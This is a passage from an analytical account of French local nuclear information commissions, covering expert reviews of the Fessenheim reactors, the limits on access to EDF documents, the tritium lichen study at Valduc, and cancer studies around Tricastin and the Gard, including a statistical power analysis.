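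The most useful exchange that evening was about how long people would have to read the file. The public inquiry file would contain a more readable study of the risks instead of the safety report, which people could still consult during the inquiry. Ledergerber thought 30 days was short for a file of that size. The commission's president, Raphaël Schellenberger, promised to send members the dismantling file as soon as it officially arrived, well before the inquiry. The prefecture received it on 3 October 2023, and the inquiry opened on 25 March 2024. If Schellenberger sent it promptly, members had several months to read papers that most residents saw for five weeks.

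The meeting of 10 October 2024 was open to the public and was one of only two that year, according to the Collectivité européenne d'Alsace. EDF gave one radiation dose figure covering both its own staff and its contractors, and one accident rate for the site. Someone asked for separate figures for the two groups, which mattered because contractors would soon outnumber EDF's employees by more than two to one. The site's director replied that EDF tracked both closely but that he did not have the numbers with him. He added that the year's two accidents leading to time off work had both involved contractors. CLIS de Fessenheim's *Compte-rendu de la CLIS publique du 10 octobre 2024* (2025) records no promise to send the figures. The commission could have requested them in writing afterwards, but asking in a meeting is evidently not enough to obtain a document.

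Other questions drew fuller answers. One person noticed that EDF had sent 684 tonnes of old steam generators to Sweden for recycling but reported only about 600 tonnes of recovered steel, and asked where the rest had gone. EDF explained that the cut pieces, dust and slag were coming back to France as waste. Another person challenged the classification of the generators as very low-level waste. EDF conceded that the classification was true of only part of the lower sections, and said it would cut out the more radioactive tubes and return them to France. Both questioners had checked figures that EDF had already given, and neither needed confidential papers.

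The answers also show how much control the operator has over what is called an incident. When asked about an incident in which a water-level problem had stopped a barge of steam generator parts for several days, EDF replied that it was not an incident, because its procedures provided for such a stop. EDF may well be right. But the operator has a duty to notify the commission only of incidents, and it is usually the first to decide whether something is one.

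Residents who missed the October meeting waited about six months for the official minutes. Those for 2023 are dated 18 April 2024, and those for 2024 are dated 24 April 2025. The format of the meetings has changed little since. In June 2026, under a new president, the commission again heard the regulator and the operator review the past year and the site's discharges, according to EDF's monthly newsletter for the plant, *L'Essentiel* (2026).

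### The problem of knowing what to ask for

At the same meeting in October 2024, someone asked why the events that the regulator had noted did not appear in that newsletter. The reply was that the regulator's criticism of radiation protection at the site rested mostly on mishaps too minor for EDF to have to declare, which was probably why EDF had not reported them. The audience knew about these mishaps only from the presentation by the regulator's representative, so nobody could have requested a list of them beforehand.

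The main weakness of the commissions' right to information is that they can request only what they know or suspect exists. Their rules do not oblige an operator to give them an index of its documents, and a request for everything about safety would produce more paper than a part-time adviser could read. A commission also cannot tell from a reply alone whether anything is missing. Before the fire, a careful member at Blayais could have asked the authorities where the department's PCBs were and received an inventory that omitted the power station.

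Sometimes the regulator does not know about a problem either, as with the irregularities at Creusot Forge, and a right of access to its files would not help. More often somebody knows but has no duty to volunteer the information. Automatic disclosure works better in those cases because it does not depend on someone asking the right question. The inspection letters are one example, and another is Fessenheim's standing agenda item on level 1 events since the last meeting. In October 2024 that item took a single sentence because there had been none. There had been two lesser events that year: a smoke detector with a radioactive source that workers had failed to replace, and a discharge of brine above the permitted concentration. These came up because the site's director included them in his own presentation.

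## Expert reviews of the Fessenheim reactors

A commission that lacks technical knowledge can hire experts who know which documents to request, if its president proposes a study and the plenary votes for it. The Fessenheim commission hired experts for all three of reactor 1's ten-yearly reviews, in 1989, 1999 and 2009. They read EDF's files on a working reactor and questioned the engineers responsible for it. The 2009 review is the best documented because the experts printed their whole contract at the back of their report.

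### The reviews of 1989 and 1999

In 1989 the commission hired seven experts: three French, three German and one Belgian. The department paid their full fees, equivalent to €43,000, according to CLIS de Fessenheim's *Mise en œuvre de la visite décennale 3*.

The experts struggled to get documents. In April 2014, Monique Sené, a French physicist who took part, told a parliamentary inquiry into the costs of nuclear power that the government's safety directorate eventually gave the experts access but that EDF was not ready to (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 43*, 2014). She credited the Belgian expert, Professor Gillon, with making the job possible. He had worked for the International Atomic Energy Agency and had taken part in similar reviews in Belgium.

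Her husband Raymond Sené, also a physicist, told the inquiry that the couple and Gillon had warned about hydrogen in 1989. In a severe accident, overheated fuel can release hydrogen, which may explode inside the reactor building. A recombiner prevents this by turning the hydrogen into water. Sené said officials replied that there was no risk. At the time, he said, the only recombiner in the French fleet was at Fessenheim, still unassembled. He said France took more than ten years to accept the risk, and that EDF then fitted recombiners at its plants and boasted about them.

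Sené testified under oath, but he was describing his own success 25 years later. Hydrogen had already exploded at Three Mile Island, the American plant where a core partly melted in 1979, and an international research programme was studying the problem. EDF therefore had other reasons to change its mind. The experts were right early, but it is unclear how much their warning influenced EDF.

For the 1999 review, the commission chose a single group, GSIEN (*Groupement de scientifiques pour l'information sur l'énergie nucléaire*). The Senés had founded this association of scientists in 1975, a year after they and others called for a halt to the nuclear programme until the authorities had consulted the public. GSIEN examined the safety and environmental effects of reactor 1 and then, in 2000, the safety of reactor 2. It charged €40,000, and the department and the regulator each paid half.

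*Rapport sur la visite décennale n°3 du réacteur 1* (Brom, Gary and colleagues, 2010) quotes GSIEN's conclusions from that time. GSIEN found conditions better than in 1989, but documents still came slowly. It had accepted a confidentiality clause, and EDF brought the clause up again with each request. When the experts finished, they still lacked the Fessenheim part of the national file on reactor vessels. They also called one sounding every ten years "a bit illusory" and asked for continuous monitoring by experts from outside the regulator, the operator and the builders.

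GSIEN's main open question was whether the vessel of reactor 1 would withstand radiation beyond thirty years. According to the commission's slides, the regulator then asked EDF for explanations and further checks on the problems GSIEN had raised. This is the most direct effect that anyone claims for the reviews. But the regulator had already questioned EDF about the reactor's lifetime. By GSIEN's own account, EDF took ten years to answer, and the regulator still did not accept its case for a forty-year lifetime.

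### Topics, tender and price

Preparations for the 2009 review began almost two years ahead. ASN had not yet issued its guide to commissions' role in these reviews, so the Fessenheim commission worked out its own procedure. One of its expert members listed possible topics, and in early 2008 the bureau, with ASN's support, chose six: the vessel, the main cooling circuit, the steam generators, the reactor building, past incidents and the fuel.

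So the regulator helped choose what the commission's experts would look at. Nothing suggests that it kept awkward topics off the list, which included the vessel, the most sensitive subject at the plant. But all six topics were about EDF's work rather than the regulator's.

In September 2008 the commission put out a public call for bids. GSIEN, CERAP and Eichrom Lab asked for the tender file, but only GSIEN made an offer, on 3 October. It won the contract for €38,500.

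The agreement between the department, ASN, the plant and the experts gives a total cost of €50,000, including tax. It also covered experts whom the commissions' national association was to nominate, which may account for part of the difference. The department and ASN again paid half each. The department paid the experts in stages, with the last 40% due after the final report, and then reclaimed ASN's half, so GSIEN never had to invoice the regulator.

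A review on this scale would have cost the average commission about two and a half years' income. Fessenheim's commission could afford one because its department was willing to pay and ASN matched the money.

### The terms of the agreement

The experts had to put their questions to the plant in writing, and EDF agreed to answer them. If EDF needed time to gather the information, it had to say how long, and if it could not share something, it had to explain why. The commission and ASN received copies of the questions and replies. This created a written record that a commission member who asks a question in a meeting does not have.

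The experts could also put questions to ASN and meet its staff, although the programme had to fit ASN's workload. They could visit the plant, but EDF could restrict visits for reasons of security or business secrecy. If the experts and the plant disagreed on a point, ASN was to hear of it and could state its position, but did not have to. A disagreement could therefore remain unresolved until ASN ruled on the reactor as a whole.

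The agreement treated EDF's documents differently from the experts' conclusions. Some documents could remain confidential under the exceptions in the 2006 act, and the experts and the commission's representatives promised not to pass those on. The commission kept the right to publish all or part of the report within the same limits. GSIEN had likewise read its earlier clause as covering "documents, not our opinions".

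The experts had to present their report to the plant, ASN and the bureau at least fifteen days before the commission's closing meeting. EDF had ten days to comment but no right to change the text.

All the parties also agreed to make no public or media statements outside the commission's plenary sessions. Only the commission's president could release the report to the press, after the closing meeting, and the experts could not use it when talking to journalists. These rules also protected the experts, since EDF could not attack them in the newspapers while they worked. But if the experts had found something alarming in the middle of the outage, they could have told ASN and the commission at once, while residents would have had to wait for the next plenary.

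### Five people and a long outage

The team had five members. Jean-Marie Brom, Gérard Gary and the two Senés came from GSIEN, and David Boilley from the commissions' national association. In spring 2009 they held three preparatory meetings, on the vessel, the fuel, and the pressure and temperature changes the reactor's circuits had undergone. EDF shut the reactor down on 17 October for a planned 91 days, but the outage lasted 160.

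The experts went to the site five times between September 2009 and May 2010 and saw the waste stores, the control system and the work to strengthen buildings against earthquakes. In December they entered the reactor building while a robot was inspecting the vessel, and visited the laboratories that received its signals. Monique Sené told the 2014 inquiry that GSIEN made a point of being there during the inspection to talk to the engineers.

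This was still very little time. Brom and colleagues point out that teams of EDF engineers spend nearly ten years preparing each ten-yearly review, and warned that "6 or 7 meetings", a few visits and a reading of the files could give only an incomplete view.

Within those limits, they found nothing alarming. They confirmed that EDF rigorously applied the rules on the vessel, though they doubted the rules were sufficient. GSIEN had no reason to flatter EDF, so these favourable findings deserve at least as much weight as the criticisms.

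### The steel of the vessel

The reactor vessel is a steel cylinder 14 metres high, 4 metres across and 20 centimetres thick. It holds the core in water at about 300 °C and 155 times atmospheric pressure. It cannot be replaced, for technical and financial reasons. The safety case assumes that it will not break, so the safety systems are not required to cope with a rupture.

Warm steel bends before it breaks, but below its transition temperature it snaps. Raymond Sené explained this to the deputies with a Jack London story about a trapper whose axe shatters in extreme cold. In a new vessel the transition temperature is well below zero and hardly matters. But neutrons from the core knock atoms in the steel out of place, which hardens it and raises the transition temperature over the years. In an accident, the emergency system sends cold water into the hot, pressurized vessel, and the shock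 could break the vessel if its steel has become brittle and already has a flaw.

EDF tracks this process with small samples of the same steel, kept in capsules inside the vessel. Most capsules spend some years close to the core, where the neutrons are denser than at the vessel wall, so the samples age faster. EDF occasionally removes a capsule and breaks the samples to measure the transition temperature. The capsule it removed in 2005 had aged by the equivalent of 38 years.

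Brom and colleagues compared these measurements for the two most sensitive parts of the vessel with the upper bounds that EDF had calculated for forty years of operation.

| Part of the vessel | When new | EDF's upper bound at 40 years | Result from the samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steel ring C1 | −22 °C | 58 °C | 27 °C |
| Weld joining the rings | −20 °C | 85 °C | 63 °C |

Lower values mean less aging, so the samples had aged less than EDF's formula allowed for, which the experts acknowledged was good news. But EDF had given no margin of error for these values. The experts put it at about 30 °C either way, or even more, because the results scatter widely and a reliable curve requires many samples. Adding 30 °C would put the ring at 57 °C, just inside EDF's bound, and the weld at 93 °C, well outside it.

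Part of the gap at the weld also comes from a difference in neutron dose. EDF calculated its 85 °C for 6.5 × 10¹⁹ neutrons per square centimetre, while the measured value corresponds to about 5.05 × 10¹⁹. In EDF's formula, the radiation-dependent part of the temperature rise grows as the dose to the power 0.59. At the lower dose the formula gives about 74 °C, which removes roughly half of the apparent 22 °C margin.

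The vessel was not necessarily unsafe. EDF expected the wall to have received 5.24 × 10¹⁹ neutrons per square centimetre ten years after the review, still below the limit. But the experts complained that nobody could tell how large the real margin was, because EDF had made many pessimistic assumptions, such as an imaginary flaw at the spot that receives the most radiation. Brom and colleagues argued that engineers do this when they do not understand a process well enough to calculate it precisely. They also wanted EDF to express the vessel's remaining life in neutrons, since a figure in years depends on how hard EDF runs the reactor.

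The robot found no new flaws. A known flaw in ring C1, about 5 millimetres deep and first recorded in 2000, had not grown by more than the measurement error. The experts' best criticism was of how EDF checked this result. Two teams, one from EDF and one from a subsidiary of the manufacturer Areva, read the robot's data independently, but both relied on the same measurements and software. Neither team could find a flaw that the robot had missed, and a software bug could lead both to the same wrong diagnosis.

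ASN's inspectors had already objected to a similar arrangement at Fessenheim. In January 2008 they found that the control room and the safety engineer, who were supposed to check each other's calculations before the reactor started, were using the same program. Raymond Sené said in 2014 that GSIEN's warning about the robot seemed to have been heeded. He thought that people stop noticing what they walk past every day, and this is a good example. The objection could be made without secret documents, by looking at the whole chain and asking where the two checks actually became independent.

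The experts also disagreed with EDF about how to check the 167 penetrations, where pipes and cables pass through the wall of the reactor building. EDF examined the welds on 40 of them at Fessenheim and on a different 40 at each of three other plants, found no problem at Fessenheim, and saw no need to extend the checks. Brom and colleagues wanted EDF to check them all, or at least the same 40 at every plant, so that it could compare the results between plants. They reasonably objected that one weld of each kind cannot show whether a clean result is typical, though EDF's sample did cover almost every position once.

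### Incidents and missing documents

EDF gave the experts a list of more than 240 incidents at reactor 1 since the previous review. They found that the reactor had many more significant events than the national average. They thought EDF was replacing faulty and outdated equipment properly, but they saw a definite drift in "safety culture", the habits and attitudes that make staff follow procedures and report mistakes. The experts could not explain the drift, but they listed routine, training, staff turnover and the use of contractors as possible causes. They warned that it could eventually weaken the plant's ability to respond to a crisis.

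This finding is less solid than the measurements on the vessel, because the experts counted the incidents that the plant had declared, and a plant that declares more scrupulously looks worse. A comparison with reactor 2, which was on the same site under the same management, might have shown whether the trouble was in one reactor or across the site. The contract covered only reactor 1, and the experts regretted not having studied both.

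The experts supported their concern with two cases. On 1 December 2009 the plant declared that a check had missed corrosion in two valves. A second check had caught it, and the experts asked what protected EDF from contractors who ticked off inspections they had not made, as had happened in Japan. In the other case, ASN's inspectors found that workers had begun to dismantle a valve without the right tool and had probably exposed themselves to radiation unnecessarily. EDF did not classify this as a radiation protection incident, and the experts learned of it only from ASN's inspection letter.

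The letters also helped the experts examine a spill of fuel oil that had polluted the groundwater in October 2009. EDF had told the commission about the spill, but the experts received no list of environmental incidents. They learned from the inspectors that the plant had no monitoring wells immediately downstream of its chemical store and fuel tanks, or at the edge of the site.

Brom and colleagues reported that the experts had easily obtained documents on general questions, but that EDF provided documents on specific points only if the experts had already heard of a problem and asked. In 1989 and 1999, the experts had found that they could miss important matters because EDF had not mentioned them, and in 2010 they could not be sure that their requests were complete. So even with experts, the commission had trouble knowing what to ask for. But the experts were better able to deal with this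 because they knew which other documents to read, including inspection letters, IRSN's assessments and the national inventory of radioactive waste.

They needed that inventory because EDF did not supply its own. They had asked for annual figures on the radioactive waste the plant had produced, removed and stored over the ten years since the previous review, and had received none by June 2010. The agreement required EDF at least to give a date or a reason. The national inventory showed what was on site in 2008, including 47 tonnes of sludge that EDF had not yet packaged and the old steam generators in a storage bunker. It did not show whether the stock was growing, which the annual figures would have shown.

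The timetable was a more serious problem. The contract required the experts to finish within two months of the end of the outage, but EDF's file on the reactor's fitness for further operation was not due until September 2010, and the experts expected ASN's analysis of it in January 2011. They therefore delivered their opinion before they could see the document on which the regulator would largely base its decision. They wrote that their opinion would not be enough to inform the commission fully, and asked that its working group study the later file.

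### The concrete base

The reactor building stands on a thick concrete slab, the *radier*. In the worst accidents, the core melts, mixes with the surrounding metal and collects at the bottom of the reactor vessel. If this mixture melted through the vessel, it would fall onto the slab and begin to erode the concrete. The slab would then be the last barrier between the molten core and the ground.

IRSN had already asked for a thicker slab at Fessenheim. It considered the work feasible, though it acknowledged that workers would receive high radiation doses. EDF had proposed no change. Brom and colleagues quoted IRSN's position, asked how far EDF had got in considering the question, and listed the slab among the important questions still open.

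The experts also argued that the molten fuel at Three Mile Island had come close to piercing the vessel, although the reactor had run for only three months and its fuel was producing relatively little residual heat. Fuel that had spent longer in a reactor would produce more of this heat, and EDF had since been moving towards getting more energy out of each fuel load.

On 4 July 2011 the regulator gave its opinion that reactor 1 could run for ten more years after its review, subject to conditions. ASN (2011) named two main requirements, including strengthening the slab by 30 June 2013. A deputy, Francis Hillmeyer, counted about forty technical requirements, according to the Assemblée nationale's *Question au Gouvernement n° 3449*.

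The requirement on the slab almost certainly came from IRSN. Its experts had made the request before GSIEN reported, had done the technical work, and routinely advised ASN. The Fukushima accident in March 2011, between GSIEN's report and ASN's decision, must also have made a core meltdown harder to dismiss as hypothetical. The commission's experts took up the demand, explained it to local politicians and associations, and put on record that EDF had not answered. This may have made it harder for EDF to drop the matter, but there is no sign that ASN would have decided differently without them.

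The commission ordered a similar review of reactor 2, whose outage lasted from April 2011 to March 2012, and the experts delivered it in June 2012. ASN's *Poursuite d'exploitation du réacteur n°2 de la centrale nucléaire de Fessenheim* (2013) lists the review among its references. But the review is missing from its list of what ASN's new requirements took into account, which includes the earlier decision on reactor 1, the standards for newer plants, operating experience and ASN's own inspections. That list is not exhaustive, so some of the experts' remarks may still have influenced the regulator.

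Claims of more modest effects are easier to believe. Raymond Sené told the deputies that a colleague who specialized in mechanics had pressed ASN and EDF on the lack of any theory of how cracks spread in steel that is still ductile. ASN had recently taken on a doctoral student to study the question. Sené said, "At least our efforts will have been good for something."

### Fewer experts and a different kind of review

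ASN published its guide for commissions, *Implication locale des CLI dans les 3èmes visites décennales*, on 1 June 2010, the same month as the report on reactor 1. It has chapters on contracts with experts, confidentiality and the use of the results, much the same problems that the Fessenheim agreement had already settled. The version on the national association's website, ANCCLI (2014), offers several levels of involvement to suit a commission's means, the simplest being to receive information from ASN. The guide gives priority to the first reactor on each site to reach its third review. A commission that lacked time to study that reactor could study the next one instead.

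GSIEN also carried out reviews at Blayais and Golfech, and by 2015 about ten commissions had ordered an expert appraisal of some kind, according to ASN. That figure includes environmental sampling campaigns, which are quite different from reading a reactor's files.

It is unclear whether any commission has ordered a review like Fessenheim's since then. The obvious occasion would have been the fourth reviews of the 900-megawatt reactors, which determine whether the reactors can run beyond forty years. The national association and IRSN instead organised a joint discussion for those reviews, according to *Concertation à l'occasion du 4eme réexamen* (2019). The discussion consisted of five working-group meetings between 2014 and 2016, a two-day seminar in October 2016 with ASN and the commission for the Tricastin site, and three follow-up meetings in 2017 and 2018.

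Such meetings are cheaper than a commissioned review, reach members from many sites, and start years before the outage, when their questions can still influence the work. GSIEN never had that advantage. But participants discuss the files with the people who carry out the official assessment, and nobody writes a separate report for the commission. This difference from a commissioned review has mattered more since 2025, because most of IRSN's experts now work for the regulator.

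The lack of experts is probably one reason for the change. GSIEN had about 400 members when it started and 42 in 2014. Monique Sené told the deputies that its members were no longer young and that she saw no organisation ready to take over, although other groups did study official files in depth. She said that only three people usually carried out a review: the two Senés and a metallurgist. The single bid in 2008 was an earlier sign of the shortage. Few people who have never worked for EDF, its suppliers or the regulator can understand a file on vessel steel, and a fee of €50,000, shared among five people for more than a year's part-time work, was unlikely to attract new experts.

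The national association's scientific committee, made up of volunteers from various fields, has filled part of the gap. In the autumn of 2012 EDF applied to change the rules on Fessenheim's water use and discharges, and gave the commission the file within days. The commission asked the committee to study the file, but the committee received a paper copy only in March 2013, according to ANCCLI's *Avis CS sur DARPE Fessenheim* (2014). Among other things, the committee noticed that the application did not mention the procedure for making such a file available to the public. In 2015 it was still checking whether ASN had included its recommendations in the draft decisions. The job was smaller than a ten-yearly review, but the experts followed it through to the regulator's text, which GSIEN could not do under the 2009 contract.

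Fessenheim's commission made the same change for its own meetings. In March 2021, with the plant closed, it thanked Monique Sené for her many years of work and decided not to give its last expert seat to a named person. The national association now sends a specialist from a pool of about fifteen, depending on the agenda, according to CLIS de Fessenheim's *Compte rendu CLIS 30 mars 2021* (2021). The commission can get a specialist in dismantling or waste, but it no longer has its own expert who has followed the site from one review to the next.

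## Studies of radioactivity and health around the sites

GSIEN could review the Fessenheim reactors only because EDF had signed an agreement to let it in. A commission can also order studies of the surrounding area, such as its river water, soil, food or the health of people nearby, which require little or nothing from the operator. It still needs money and a laboratory, and for medical data it also needs clearance from the CNIL, the French data protection authority. Studies that measure radioactive substances have given much clearer answers than those that count illnesses.

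### The lichens of Valduc

The CEA maintains France's nuclear warheads at Valduc, a secret military site north of Dijon that opened in 1957. The site uses tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen that loses half its activity about every twelve years and escapes easily as gas or water vapour. The 1981 circular on commissions did not cover military sites. In 1995, after several organisations had repeatedly asked about pollution, the departmental council hired CRIIRAD, an independent radioactivity laboratory, to test the area's drinking water. CRIIRAD found tritium and published its results despite the confidentiality clauses in its contract. In 1996, after an outcry, the council set up SEIVA, a liaison body that works much like a commission, with a physics professor as its president.

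A 1998 official report disclosed that the CEA had burned tritium waste in the open air. According to Baudé and colleagues, SEIVA asked what the waste was and how much there had been, got no satisfactory answer, and decided to reconstruct the history itself.

It chose lichens because they live long, are easy to collect and accumulate tritium from their surroundings. About a quarter of the tritium a lichen took up in 1975 would still be there in 2000. Olivier Daillant, who ran a mycological observatory in the neighbouring department, agreed to lead the study if the observatory could use the results. The partners picked samples by species, age, distance from the site and prevailing wind. A university laboratory in Göttingen, Germany, did 14 analyses for 27,000 francs (about €4,100), and the department and the regulator split the cost. The CEA was a party to the agreement and hoped to run its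 own tests on the samples.

The results, released in 2001, showed that the lichens held more tritium close to the site and downwind of it. The CEA then handed over its measurements of tritium in the air, which showed a peak in the 1970s, but did not provide the history of its releases. SEIVA's environment committee decided against more lichen work, which it considered long-term research outside its job of scrutiny.

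Daillant carried on without SEIVA. *Les lichens, intégrateurs de tritium et de carbone 14* (Daillant, 2004) describes results for radioactive carbon as well as tritium, some of which the team had presented at a conference that the International Atomic Energy Agency co-organised in Slovenia. Daillant disagreed with the CEA about the impact of the releases, and in 2005 the local and national press covered his findings. SEIVA formed a new committee and asked the CEA again, and this time the CEA supplied figures for 1963 to 2004. They showed a release of about 100 grams of tritium in 1975, compared with about 1 gram a year recently.

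A gram of tritium has an activity of roughly 360,000 gigabecquerels (a gigabecquerel is a billion radioactive decays per second). ANCCLI (2021) reports that each French nuclear power station released between 620 and 3,380 gigabecquerels of tritium into the air a year in 2014–2016. Valduc's 1975 release was therefore about ten thousand times the annual release of the highest-emitting power station, and even a gram a year is about a hundred times that station's release.

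The fourteen samples showed that something had happened and gave Daillant a reason to continue, but they could not have yielded the figure of 100 grams. The CEA disclosed its records only after newspapers had written about his work. SEIVA deserves credit for raising the question, thinking of lichens and asking a second time, but it had declined to take part in the step that seems to have prompted the CEA to disclose them.

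SEIVA kept taking its own measurements, which revealed some differences from the CEA's results. Slides from the French radiation protection society (SFRP, 2009) compare the two sets of results for mushrooms, vegetables, wheat and apples, using the ratio of tritium bound in a plant's organic matter to tritium in its water. In 16 comparisons, the CEA's ratios ranged from 0.4 to 2.6 and SEIVA's from 0.4 to 11. In the three cases where SEIVA found 11, the CEA had found 0.9. A high ratio may mean that tritium builds up in the plant, or only that the plant grew when the air contained more tritium. In ASNR's *Livre blanc du Tritium* (2026), the CEA says that neither its own monitoring nor SEIVA's shows any build-up.

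### Readable figures on the Loire

The commissions near the Loire power stations had a different problem. Operators, state laboratories and campaigners already took thousands of measurements a year around French plants, but commission members could hardly find the results, let alone understand them. In 2005 IRSN began a pilot project with the commission at Saint-Laurent-des-Eaux. The commissions at Dampierre and Chinon soon joined, and the fourth Loire commission, at Belleville, was also invited.

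They first listed who measured what, then selected series that went back 10, 20 or 40 years and covered the whole river basin. The members asked for maps and graphs, consistent units and fewer averages, because averages hide the variations that residents worry about. IRSN wrote a first report on Saint-Laurent, and one for the whole basin was due in early 2009.

An operator compares its discharges with its own limits, but a study of the whole basin can address the combined discharges of the four power stations, which people living downstream want to know. ANCCLI's ranges for 2014–2016 allow a rough estimate for tritium. Chinon and Dampierre each discharged between 28,500 and 56,800 gigabecquerels a year into the water, and Belleville and Saint-Laurent between 38,800 and 72,500 each, for a total of 135,000 to 259,000. If the lower river carries about 650 cubic metres a second on average, the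 yearly mean concentration is roughly 7 to 13 becquerels per litre, compared with the French quality reference of 100 for drinking water. But in a dry summer, or just after a discharge, the concentration could be several times the mean, which a yearly figure would not show.

The same weakness affects the best-known recent map of tritium in French tap water. In July 2019 ACRO, an association that monitors radioactivity, mapped the health ministry's average values for 2016 and 2017. The local association Reve86 (2019) reported that tritium was present in the water of at least 268 communes with 6.4 million people, and that no value exceeded 100 becquerels per litre. CRIIRAD considers a limit of 100 becquerels too lax.

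### Sampling with and without a commission

More recent campaigns have been far larger than the one at Valduc. Between 2019 and 2021, specialists studied the surroundings of the Saint-Alban power station, on the Rhône. They took more than 960 samples, including 263 of tritium in air and 101 of land plants and food, and carried out more than 1,200 analyses. They also surveyed over 270 residents about their way of life, because a person's radiation dose depends partly on habits such as eating home-grown vegetables. According to SFRP (2021), the local commission set up a group that met seven times to follow the work, and the team presented it to the commission six times. Members could ask questions during the study, but specialists ran it.

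At Golfech, opponents of the power station arranged a study of the river environment without the commission. Members of the association Stop Golfech collected the samples, CRIIRAD carried out the study, and Friends of the Earth and an anti-nuclear network paid for it. Réseau Sortir du nucléaire's *Étude de la contamination radioactive du milieu aquatique par les rejets* (2023) argues that the public cannot get near the official monitoring equipment but that people can learn to sample soil, air, water and plants. Since they can, this work does not require a commission. But a commission can offer an arrangement like the one at Valduc, where the operator signed an agreement on the study beforehand, which makes it harder to object to the sampling afterwards. Sceptics of the Golfech study could point out that campaigners paid for it and collected the samples.

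### A cancer register for the Gard

In the mid-1990s, people living near Marcoule, a nuclear site on the Rhône in the Gard department, asked their commission about its effect on health. The commission had epidemiologists from Nîmes University Hospital survey malignant blood disorders and thyroid cancers in children under 15. They found no excess cases, and the results were published with the study's limitations.

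A survey covers one period and cannot detect a later rise. The Gard commission therefore wanted a register, a permanent record of every new cancer in the department, with diagnoses confirmed by pathologists. The Manche department, where the La Hague plant stands, had recently won permission for one after similar worries. The Gard commission brought together the departmental council, health insurers, associations and industry. A register could also be used to study pesticides and chemicals, which interested partners who might not have paid for a nuclear study alone.

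The register started in 2001 and produced its first results in 2002. Baudé and colleagues put the cost at €0.15 to €0.20 per inhabitant, or very roughly €100,000 to €130,000 for the Gard, presumably per year. That is several times the average commission's income at the time. The commission could start a register but not keep it going, and it depended on several national bodies for official recognition.

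The government, however, told the Assemblée nationale in about 2008 that it preferred to strengthen existing registers rather than create new ones. In 2010 the team that studied cancers around Tricastin wrote that no general cancer register covered any of the four departments there, including the Gard. By then the Gard's register had either stopped or never gained recognition. The Institut national du cancer lists a general register for the Manche but none for the Gard.

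### The Tricastin study

Tricastin, further up the Rhône, has uranium plants and a power station. In June 2006, during the public inquiry into a new enrichment plant, the environmental federation FRAPNA asked for a study of cancers in the area before the plant opened. The inquiry commissioners agreed, and in March 2007 the local commission voted unanimously to pay for one.

Settling what to count then took more than a year. FRAPNA's representative recalls the rival proposals in *Santé publique à proximité des installations nucléaires* (2012), a guide for commissions by IRSN, InVS and ANCCLI. The operators and the state's industry directorate wanted to list the site's discharges and calculate their likely effects. FRAPNA wanted to map cancer deaths by distance from the site, using a national file that goes back to 1968. Others wanted to count the sick as well as the dead. InVS, the public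 health surveillance institute, wrote a specification based mainly on deaths and illness, and the commission approved it unanimously in July 2008. The estimated cost was €40,000.

*Étude sanitaire sur les cancers autour du site nucléaire du Tricastin* (Guye, Bernard et al., 2010) presents the regional health observatory's study of cancer around the Tricastin site. The observatory extended the study area from the 22 communes in the emergency plan to 37, with 89,000 inhabitants, because some records were available only by postcode. There was no general cancer register, so it had to estimate new cancers in adults from hospital stays and from admissions to full health insurance cover for long-term illness. Areva and EDF together held four of the 19 seats on the study's steering committee, and environmental associations held two.

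For all cancers together, the Tricastin area did not differ significantly from the four surrounding departments. Among individual cancers, only pancreatic cancer in women was more common than expected. Hospitals treated 34 women for it in four years, compared with about 21 expected, and 103 women died of it in 17 years, compared with about 78 expected. Men had no such excess, which counts against an environmental cause. The steering committee could not explain the result. It suggested a national or international study of this cancer and saw no need for further work at Tricastin.

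That reading was defensible, partly because the summary tables contain 166 comparisons, by sex, type of cancer and source of data. At the usual 5% threshold, about eight would be significant by chance alone. Guye and colleagues found 13, seven of them in the residents' favour. But four of the other six were for pancreatic cancer in women, and chance is a less plausible explanation for those.

### Seventeen expected cases

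The figures for children show how little a study of one site can settle. From 1990 to 2006 the national children's register recorded 19 malignant blood disorders, including leukaemias, in the 37 communes. About 17 cases, or one a year, would be expected at the rate of the surrounding departments. Guye and colleagues give the ratio as 111 (100 means no difference), with a 95% confidence interval from 67 to 173. The data are therefore consistent with a risk anywhere from a third below the rate in those departments to about 70% above it.

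With 17 cases expected, an excess would have been statistically significant only if the study had found at least 27. The Poisson distribution, which describes counts of rare events, gives the chance of finding at least 27 at different true levels of risk.

| True risk near the site | Average number of cases in 17 years | Chance of a significant excess |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 17 | 2% |
| 20% higher | 21 | 10% |
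| 50% higher | 26 | 42% |
| Twice as high | 34 | 91% |

The study could probably have detected a doubling of the risk, but it would have missed a 20% increase nine times out of ten.

Any real effect of a plant in normal operation is likely to be smaller still. ANCCLI (2014) published slides summarising a British study of 27,447 children with cancer, in which the risk of leukaemia rose by about 12% for each millisievert of natural gamma radiation. One millisievert is slightly more than the dose EDF estimates an adult near Fessenheim would receive in its worst dismantling accident scenario. At Tricastin, a 12% increase would mean two extra cases in 17 years. A study would need about 560 expected cases to have an 80% chance of detecting that increase, which would take more than five centuries to occur in the area.

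A study can also confirm an excess of cases without finding the cause. Salindres and Rousson, two communes near a chemical site in the Gard, had fewer than 7,000 inhabitants between them in 2010 and an unusually high number of glioblastomas, a type of brain tumour. Santé publique France's *Cas de glioblastomes à Salindres et Rousson (Gard)* (2024) confirms the excess, but the investigators found no local exposure common to the patients that could explain it.

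The operators' proposal at Tricastin avoids the problem of small numbers. Specialists can trace a discharge through air, water and food, estimate the dose people receive, and calculate a risk far too small to show up in a count of patients. A group of experts did this around La Hague. But the calculation depends on accurate release figures, and the CEA withheld Valduc's for years.

The other option is to pool sites. A German study in 2007 reported more childhood leukaemia than expected around nuclear power stations, and the French commissions kept getting questions about it. Researchers at Inserm, the national medical research institute, then studied 19 French sites together. They counted 14 cases of childhood leukaemia within five kilometres in 2002–2007, where national rates predicted 7.4. In Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Un surrisque mais pas de relation causale*, the epidemiologist Jacqueline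 Clavel, who led the study, said the excess could not be linked to the very low radiation from plants in normal operation. The excess did not appear over the longer period from 1990 to 2007. Chance alone would produce 14 or more cases about one time in fifty, which is suggestive but weak evidence of a real excess, especially as this was one of several periods that could have been examined.

The 2012 guide recommends that commissions use similar or identical protocols so that specialists can combine their local studies. Combined studies would be more useful than another single-site survey, but a commission would have less freedom to choose its own question. For adults, combining studies also depends on cancer registers, which covered only 22% of the population according to a government reply to the Assemblée nationale. SFRP (2015) describes a study of adult cancers within 20 kilometres of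 power stations that could include only six sites with a general register and one with a thyroid register, and could not include Tricastin. One of the six was Flamanville, which was covered by the Manche register that the La Hague commission had helped to obtain.

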